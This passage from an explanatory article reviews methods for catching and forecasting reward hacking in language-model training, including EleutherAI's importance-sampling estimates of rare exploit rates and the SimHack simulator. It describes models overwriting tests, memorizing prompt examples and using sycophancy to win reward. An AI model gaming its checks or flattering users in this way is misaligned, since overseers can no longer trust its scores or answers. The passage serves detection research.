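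Filtering by fingerprints did best on all three tasks but still scored far below training without the loophole. Some of the differences are small. The three-point lead over truncation on logic is seven questions out of 230, which could easily be due to chance.

### Looking for exploits before they spread

All these methods work only if exploits are common enough to appear in a sample. If a policy exploits its verifier once in a million attempts, a sample of 10,000 responses will probably contain no examples. Reinforcement learning could still make the exploit common later.

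The research group EleutherAI tried to measure such small probabilities with importance sampling. The idea is to start the model's reasoning with a few words that make an exploit more likely, and then correct for how unlikely the model was to write those words unprompted. If p is the probability of the opening under the model and q is its probability under the process that supplied it, the estimated exploit rate is the average of

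(1 if the response is an exploit, otherwise 0) × p / q

For example, if a process supplies an opening with probability 1 in 10,000 and the model would produce it with probability 1 in 100 million, each exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, gpt-oss-20b, on exploits with no reasoning attached. They then let this copy write its own reasoning and used the beginnings as natural openings. They tracked the original model as it learned to exploit vulnerable programming tests.

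The method's early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, it estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, when the actual rate was about 3 in 10,000. At checkpoint 15, its estimate was too low by a factor of about 90,000. The estimates became roughly accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then they were too high. At checkpoint 76, the method estimated a rate of 140%, when the actual rate was 35%.

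The formula is correct on average only if the sampled openings include the ones that usually lead to exploits, and here they did not. Of 56 early exploits at checkpoint 15, 62.5% came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%. The first exploits seem to have been accidents that passed the test, whereas all the supplied openings pointed towards deliberate cheating.

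The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints separated 6 cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% of responses from 10 in which it did not, with an AUROC of 100%. But this was an easy test, because 8 of the 10 negative cases came from models that had not been trained on exploits. The model was also trained on supervised examples, not with reinforcement learning. EleutherAI concludes that the method cannot certify a training run as safe.

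*SimHack*, from October 2026, predicts the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses will be hacks, rather than measuring how common hacks are now. For each training prompt, it tracks the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or neither. It draws simulated responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities according to which responses earned more than the average reward for their prompt. A hack on one prompt can raise the probability of hacks on others, and the simulator learns the size of these effects from a few real training runs.

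The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, which differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of responses per prompt. Its predictions of the median step at which hacking took over were off by an average of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. Both methods had zero error on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of the responses there. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. Its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking.

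A higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an earlier takeover. Sampling more responses per prompt made hacking take over sooner, probably because hacks were more likely to turn up. Putting easy problems first also tended to bring the takeover forward. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. This fits Wu and Tang's finding about the shortage of honest reward. The researchers then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, which delayed the takeover in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

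The simulator needs reference runs that use the same set of prompts as the planned run, and a detector that has already labelled the hacks in those reference runs. An exploit that the detector does not recognize would count as a correct or failed response, so the forecast would leave it out. The experiments covered two loopholes, overwriting the tests and memorizing the examples in the prompt.

### What each method requires

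| Method | Labels | Known exploit | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Verdicts on hundreds or thousands of responses | No | No, but it needs an earlier model for comparison |
| Intervention test | None, but somebody must decide what should affect the score | A suspected feature or loophole | No |
| Truncation method | None | No | Yes, the initial policy |
| Gradient fingerprints | Inspection of 32 responses | No | No, but some responses must be honest |
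| Importance sampling | Examples of exploits | Yes, or similar ones | No |
| *SimHack* | A label for every response in the reference runs | Yes | No |

The methods can complement one another. The truncation method or gradient fingerprints can suggest what an unknown loophole might be, a counterfactual test can confirm it, and an audit can show whether exploiting it has lowered overall quality.

The choice is narrower for padding, flattery and other exploits of open-ended questions, because researchers have tested the last four methods in the table only on mathematics, programming and logic, where each problem has a checkable answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues mention sycophancy as an exploit that plausible reasoning can hide. Agreeing with a user should take little effort, but giving a good answer to a simple question also takes little effort, so the truncation method might not be able to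 tell them apart.
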